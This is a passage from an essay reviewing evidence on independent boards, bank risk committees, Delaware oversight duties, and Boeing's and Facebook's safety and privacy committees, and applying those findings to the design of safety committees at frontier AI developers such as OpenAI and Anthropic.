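The best-known test of this idea is *When are outside directors effective?* (Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, 2010). An early draft (2007) sets out the theory that a company's value depends on whether insiders or outsiders control the board, and on the cost to outsiders of becoming informed. In this model, a higher cost reduces the company's value under either kind of board, but reduces it more when outsiders are in control.

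In an example with invented numbers, a company is worth 100 − C if insiders control the board and 110 − 2C if outsiders do. Outsider control therefore adds 10 − C, which is a gain only when C is below 10. If the chief executive chooses the board and values a friendly one at 5, he accepts outsider control only when C is below 5. A law imposing outsider control on every company would then help those with a C between 5 and 10 and hurt those with a C above 10.

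To test this, the economists needed companies that had added outsiders for reasons unrelated to their own performance. They found them in the United States, where new rules between 1999 and 2003 required audit committees made up entirely of independent directors and, later, boards with an independent majority. Some companies already complied in 2000, while others had to change.

The study used a company's failure to comply in 2000 to predict how much more independent its board would become by 2005, and compared this predicted change with the change in performance. For example, if independence rose by 15 percentage points at companies that had to change and by 5 points at the others, the rules account for the extra 10 points. Any difference in how the two groups' profits changed is the estimated effect of those 10 points, provided the groups would otherwise have developed in the same way.

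To estimate the cost of information, the economists looked at how many financial analysts followed each company, how much their forecasts disagreed and how wrong the forecasts proved. They combined these measures into an index, and estimated an equation of this form:

change in performance = β × change in independence + γ × (change in independence × information cost) + other factors

The effect of independence is therefore β + γC. The estimate of β was positive and the estimate of γ was negative, so independence helped less as information became harder to obtain. The table shows the estimates, as Tung reports them, for a 10-percentage-point rise in the share of independent directors, or about one seat on a board of ten.

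| Measure of performance | Quarter of companies with the cheapest information | Quarter with the costliest information |
|---|---|---|
| Return on assets | Up 1.3 points | Down 1.7 points |
| Tobin's Q | Up 8.1% | Down 15.8% |
| Annual share return | Up 3.8 points | Down 2.4 points |

When the economists ignored information costs, they found no clear effect, much as Bhagat and Black had. Directors' financial expertise also made no clear difference to performance.

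Atanasov and Black (2021), in *The Trouble with Instruments*, re-examined the study and found that the two groups of companies had differed before the rules changed. When they compared only similar companies, failure to comply no longer predicted a significant change in board independence. Without that link, the method can't separate the effect of independence from the effects of other differences between the groups. Duchin and colleagues responded to an earlier version of this criticism in 2015, according to Atanasov and Black's reference list.

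Atanasov and Black found the same problem in other research based on the same rules. Coles and colleagues' best test of co-option also relied on those rules, so its results may be less reliable than they seem.

A more recent study supports the idea that inside knowledge is valuable. Companies could comply with the new rules by replacing directors or, in some cases, by reclassifying existing directors as independent, such as former employees who had left more than three years earlier. Bowen and Taillard (2025) found that return on assets fell by 2.7 percentage points at companies that had to replace directors, relative to those that could reclassify them. By contrast, Bhagat and Bolton (2013), in *Director Ownership, Governance, and Performance*, found that more independent boards were associated with worse operating performance before 2002 and better performance afterwards.

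Information is clearly hard to obtain at a frontier AI developer, since even OpenAI's own staff misread the early signs of the Hugging Face incident. If Duchin and colleagues are right, adding outsiders to the board of such a company could make the company less profitable.

That would not show that the outsiders made it less safe. A board that gave up a month's sales to fix a dangerous model would look worse on every measure in the table. Tung also points out that directors can see far more than analysts, so a company that investors find hard to assess may still be open with its board.

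The theory also implies that independence becomes more valuable as information becomes easier to get. In the invented example, a company with a C of 14 loses 4 by putting outsiders in control. If its directors hired their own technical staff and C fell to 6, outsider control would instead add 4. On this view, an AI developer may benefit little from its overseers' independence if they have no way to check what managers tell them.

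### Injuries, misconduct and recalls

Workplace safety is closer than profit to an AI safety committee's goals. In *How Board Independence Can Affect Employee Safety and Health* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024), Lixiong Guo and Zhiyan Wang summarise their research comparing companies that had to move to an independent board after 2003 with companies that did not. Injury and illness rates at the affected companies' sites fell by 9% of the sample average relative to the others. The chance of breaking federal safety rules fell by 17%.

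They also found two plausible ways directors had achieved this. The affected companies spent more on safety and more often tied part of the chief executive's pay to it.

But *Workplace Safety Incentives, Board Risk Oversight, and Employee Safety*, a 2022 conference paper on the same wave of reform, found that injuries rose at companies that moved to independent boards, and that those companies became less likely to tie executives' pay to safety. The two sets of findings are hard to reconcile, and Atanasov and Black's warning about the rule changes applies to both.

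The improvement Guo and Wang found was concentrated at companies with many long-term investors who favoured good treatment of employees. It was larger where companies faced more media coverage and a higher risk of lawsuits over labour issues. This fits the idea that independent directors protect workers when shareholders want them to, or when the directors' own reputations would otherwise suffer.

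Shareholders often have a financial reason to want fewer workplace injuries. Shen, Yerramilli and Zou, in *Executive Fiduciary Duties and Workplace Safety*, cite Cohn and Wardlaw's estimate that a one-standard-deviation rise in a company's injury rate reduces its value by 6.1%. Shareholders may have less financial reason to prevent an AI disaster whose victims have no connection to the developer, particularly if nobody can prove which model caused it.

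Evidence on misconduct is more favourable to independence. Neville, Byron and colleagues combined earlier studies from many countries and found that companies with more independent boards generally committed less misconduct. The link was stronger in less corrupt countries, which suggests that independent directors are more effective when outside authorities also enforce the rules.

Research on recalls has looked at features of boards other than independence. *The Influence of Female Directors on Product Recall Decisions*, which covers 4,271 medical recalls, found that companies recalled products more readily for minor faults as they added women to their boards. On workplace safety, *Boards of directors' influences on occupational health and safety* (Ebbevi, Von Thiele Schwarz and colleagues, 2021) found no research on how a board's activities affect what happens at work.

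Injury rates are also a poor guide to the risk of a catastrophe. The Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, killing 11 people, after seven years without an injury serious enough to keep someone off work, according to NACD, an association of American company directors. An AI developer could similarly reduce everyday complaints about its chatbot without getting any better at containing a model that attacks computer networks.

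### Banks in the 2008 crisis

A bank's failures, like an AI developer's, can do great damage to people who never dealt with it. In *Corporate Governance in the 2007-2008 Financial Crisis*, Erkens, Hung and Matos (2012) studied 296 large financial companies in 30 countries. Those with more independent boards had worse share returns between January 2007 and September 2008. They counted any director who was not a full-time employee as independent, a much looser test than Nasdaq's.

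Companies with more independent boards had not taken more risk before the crisis, judging by their share price volatility and estimated chance of default, which suggests that independent directors had not encouraged managers to gamble. But these companies raised more new capital during the crisis by selling shares. This made them safer for lenders, but selling at very low prices was expensive for existing shareholders. When the economists left out the companies that had raised capital, the link between independence and poor returns was no longer significant.

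Companies that raised more capital were also less likely to disappear from the stock market during the crisis than similar companies that raised less. Shareholders may have disliked what the independent directors did, but lenders and taxpayers had reason to welcome it. An AI safety committee faces a similar choice when it decides whether to delay a profitable model to protect the public. The bank study offers some hope that independent directors will accept the financial cost, although the directors in the study were also trying to keep their own companies from failing.

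An independent board was not enough to keep a bank out of trouble, though. Renée Adams found that banks that received government bailouts had more independent boards than other banks.

The strength of a bank's internal risk management may have mattered more. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2010) scored the 74 largest listed American bank groups on whether they had a chief risk officer, whether the officer was among the five best-paid executives, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. The score also reflected the banking experience of directors on the risk committee and how often the committee met.

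Banks with high scores in 2006 held fewer risky mortgage securities and had a smaller share of bad loans during the crisis. Over nine years, an increase of one standard deviation in a bank's score went with a fall of 0.62 standard deviations in tail risk, measured by how badly the bank's shares performed on the stock market's worst days. The version of the study that Ellul and Yerramilli published in 2013 covered a longer period and linked high scores to higher profits as well as lower tail risk.

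Cautious banks might choose both safer loans and stronger risk officers. To address this, Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself over time and adjusted for its earlier level of risk. This rules out a permanently cautious culture as the explanation, but a new chief executive who changes everything at once is harder to rule out. The score also combines the risk officer's status with the committee's qualities, so it doesn't show what a good committee would achieve without a powerful officer.

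Their paper opens with a 2008 remark by Ben Bernanke, then chair of the Federal Reserve and now an Anthropic trustee. He said that senior managers at some firms had not fully understood how exposed their firms were to risky mortgages. Managers who don't understand a risk won't reveal it to the board even if their briefings are honest, but a senior employee whose only job is to look for such risks might.

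American listed companies disclose the pay of their top executives. Once Anthropic does so, outsiders can check whether those executives include anyone responsible for safety. This would be a crude test, but the bank study suggests it is worth doing.

### The duty to look for danger

Delaware law gives directors a reason to set up a system for monitoring serious risks. Their duty to do so comes from *In re Caremark*, a 1996 case about a health care company accused of paying doctors to refer patients to it. Under the test that the Delaware Supreme Court later adopted, directors can be personally liable if they made no good-faith attempt to set up a system for reporting problems to the board, or if they had one but knowingly ignored the problems reported through it.

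Shareholders rarely win such cases because they have to show bad faith, which is much worse than carelessness. A director who tries to monitor a risk and does it badly is usually not held liable.

*Marchand v. Barnhill*, the 2019 case about contaminated ice cream, made directors' duty of oversight more demanding for risks central to a company's business. According to the complaint, Blue Bell's board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring managers to report on it. Managers had received repeated warnings about contamination, but none of these warnings appeared in the board's minutes. Blue Bell argued that it had followed food regulations and that managers had regularly discussed operations with the board. The court ruled that this was not enough, because safe food was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream.

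A court would probably treat dangerous capabilities as equally central to a company that makes only AI models. The directors of OpenAI Group PBC and Anthropic would therefore take a considerable legal risk if they had no regular way of hearing about such capabilities. A committee that meets, receives reports and follows up on warnings would give the directors a good defence.

The duty gives the public limited protection. Shareholders bring these cases on the company's behalf, and any money normally goes to the company, not to the people it injured. Courts are much more willing to punish directors for ignoring illegal conduct than for accepting a business risk that turned out badly. California's SB 53 may make more safety failures illegal, because it requires large developers to follow the risk frameworks they publish.

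Shareholders would have no obvious claim against Anthropic's trustees, or against Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, because none of them is a director of the company they oversee. At OpenAI, the attorneys general are more likely to hold the Foundation's directors to their duties.

### Boeing before and after the crashes

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, faulty data from a sensor led flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. Nearly all of Boeing's directors were outsiders, so independence in the ordinary sense had not ensured that the board paid attention to safety.

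Boeing shareholders sued, and in 2021 the Delaware Court of Chancery allowed their main claim against the directors to proceed. At that stage the judge, Morgan Zurn, had to accept well-supported allegations as true. The shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety and that none of the committees' charters mentioned it. The audit committee handled risk but, they said, concentrated on finances. They also alleged that managers told the board about safety when they chose to, and that employees had no way to take safety complaints to the directors.

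The judge also found enough evidence that the directors had ignored a warning. They treated the first crash largely as a public relations problem and did not seriously consider grounding the aircraft until after the second. The directors agreed to settle for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid, so no trial established exactly what they had known.

In August 2019, Boeing created a permanent Aerospace Safety Committee. Its first chair was Edmund Giambastiani, a retired admiral who had joined the board before the crashes. Boeing also set up a safety organisation to bring together work from across the company and report to the committee. These changes gave directors a regular time and place to discuss safety, which corrected the most obvious fault that the court later described.

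On 5 January 2024, a panel called a door plug blew out of a 737 MAX 9 shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon, but nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, found that four bolts meant to secure the plug were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug so that others could repair damaged rivets, and nobody had recorded its removal. The NTSB blamed inadequate training, guidance and oversight of factory workers. It also found that Boeing's procedure for removing parts had a long history of problems.

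One accident does not show that the committee was useless, since it may have prevented others. Directors could not have noticed four missing bolts, but a board committee should hear about repeated failures to follow a safety procedure and insist on fixing them. In February 2024, an expert panel convened by the Federal Aviation Administration found a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior managers and other staff on safety culture, and found that employees doubted whether they could report problems without retaliation. In such a company, a committee that hears mostly from senior managers would get the wrong picture.

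OpenAI's SSC could make the same mistake if it focused on test results for finished models. The equivalent of the missing bolts might be a safeguard that an engineer switched off during an experiment and forgot to turn back on. A committee is more likely to catch such a failure by asking how often staff break procedures than by reading summaries of a model's capabilities.

### Facebook's privacy committee

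Facebook's committee had much stronger protection. In July 2019, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a $5 billion penalty against the company for breaking an earlier promise to regulators about users' privacy. The accompanying order required a privacy committee of independent directors, who would be chosen by an independent nominating committee and could be removed only by a supermajority vote. The FTC wanted to limit Mark Zuckerberg's control over privacy, which would have been difficult if he could easily dismiss the people overseeing it.

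The order also gave the committee its own sources of information. An outside assessor had to report directly to the committee every quarter and could not rely mainly on managers' assurances. The committee approved the company's privacy compliance officers, and only the committee could remove them. Zuckerberg had to certify personally that the company was complying, and could face criminal penalties for a false statement.

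| | Boeing | Facebook | OpenAI's SSC | Anthropic's safety and risk committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who required the committee? | The company's own board | A federal regulator | The company at first, then two attorneys general | The company's own board |
| Special protection against removal? | None known | Yes | None known | None known |
| Guaranteed reports from an outside assessor? | None known | Yes | None known | None known |
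| Explicit power to halt a product? | None known | None known | Yes | Unclear |

Two of the FTC's five commissioners voted against the settlement. One of them, Rohit Chopra, argued that it left the company's business model and incentives largely unchanged. A committee can check whether managers follow a privacy programme, but its members are unlikely to question a business that depends on using people's data for advertising.

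The later evidence is mixed. Meta, formerly Facebook, says it has spent billions of dollars on its privacy programme since 2019. But in May 2023 the FTC accused it of failing to comply fully with the order, and said the outside assessor had found many gaps in the programme. Meta rejected the accusations and called the FTC's action a political stunt.

Some of the conduct that the FTC complained about happened before the new order took effect in 2020, so the committee could not have prevented it. The assessor's findings are better evidence about the new system. They show that someone outside management was finding faults, which was the order's purpose, but that the company still had serious ones several years later. The public record doesn't show how hard the committee pressed managers to correct them.

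The FTC proposed barring Meta from launching new products until the assessor confirmed in writing that the privacy programme fully complied with the order, which suggests it thought the existing arrangement lacked a way to block launches. OpenAI's SSC already has a comparable power over releases, but its members lack the protected seats and guaranteed outside reports that Facebook's committee received. Combining the two designs would clearly improve on either.

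### Learning without many disasters

The bank study and the Boeing and Facebook cases all suggest that overseers need well-placed people who will tell them bad news. Outside pressure from regulators, courts or investors also seems to help. Frontier developers can copy the internal arrangements quite easily. Anthropic's board, for example, could give its committee sole power to dismiss the company's senior safety officer.

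The outside oversight in these industries would be much harder to copy. Aircraft makers need government certification for each new design, and public investigators examine serious accidents. Bank supervisors can demand records and order a bank to raise capital. A company's committee is one of several checks in those industries, but at an AI developer it may be the last check before a release.

AI developers also have too few releases to show whether a committee works. Suppose 5% of major releases without a committee cause a serious incident, and a good committee halves this to 2.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 900 releases with a committee and 900 without.

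Near misses, such as a safeguard that fails during testing, are more common and would give an answer sooner. If they affected 40% of releases without a committee and 20% with one, about 80 releases in each group would be enough to detect the difference. But the count would be useful only if staff reported near misses honestly. A committee that praised managers for low numbers might discourage reporting, so an outside assessor would need to check some of the releases with no reported problems.
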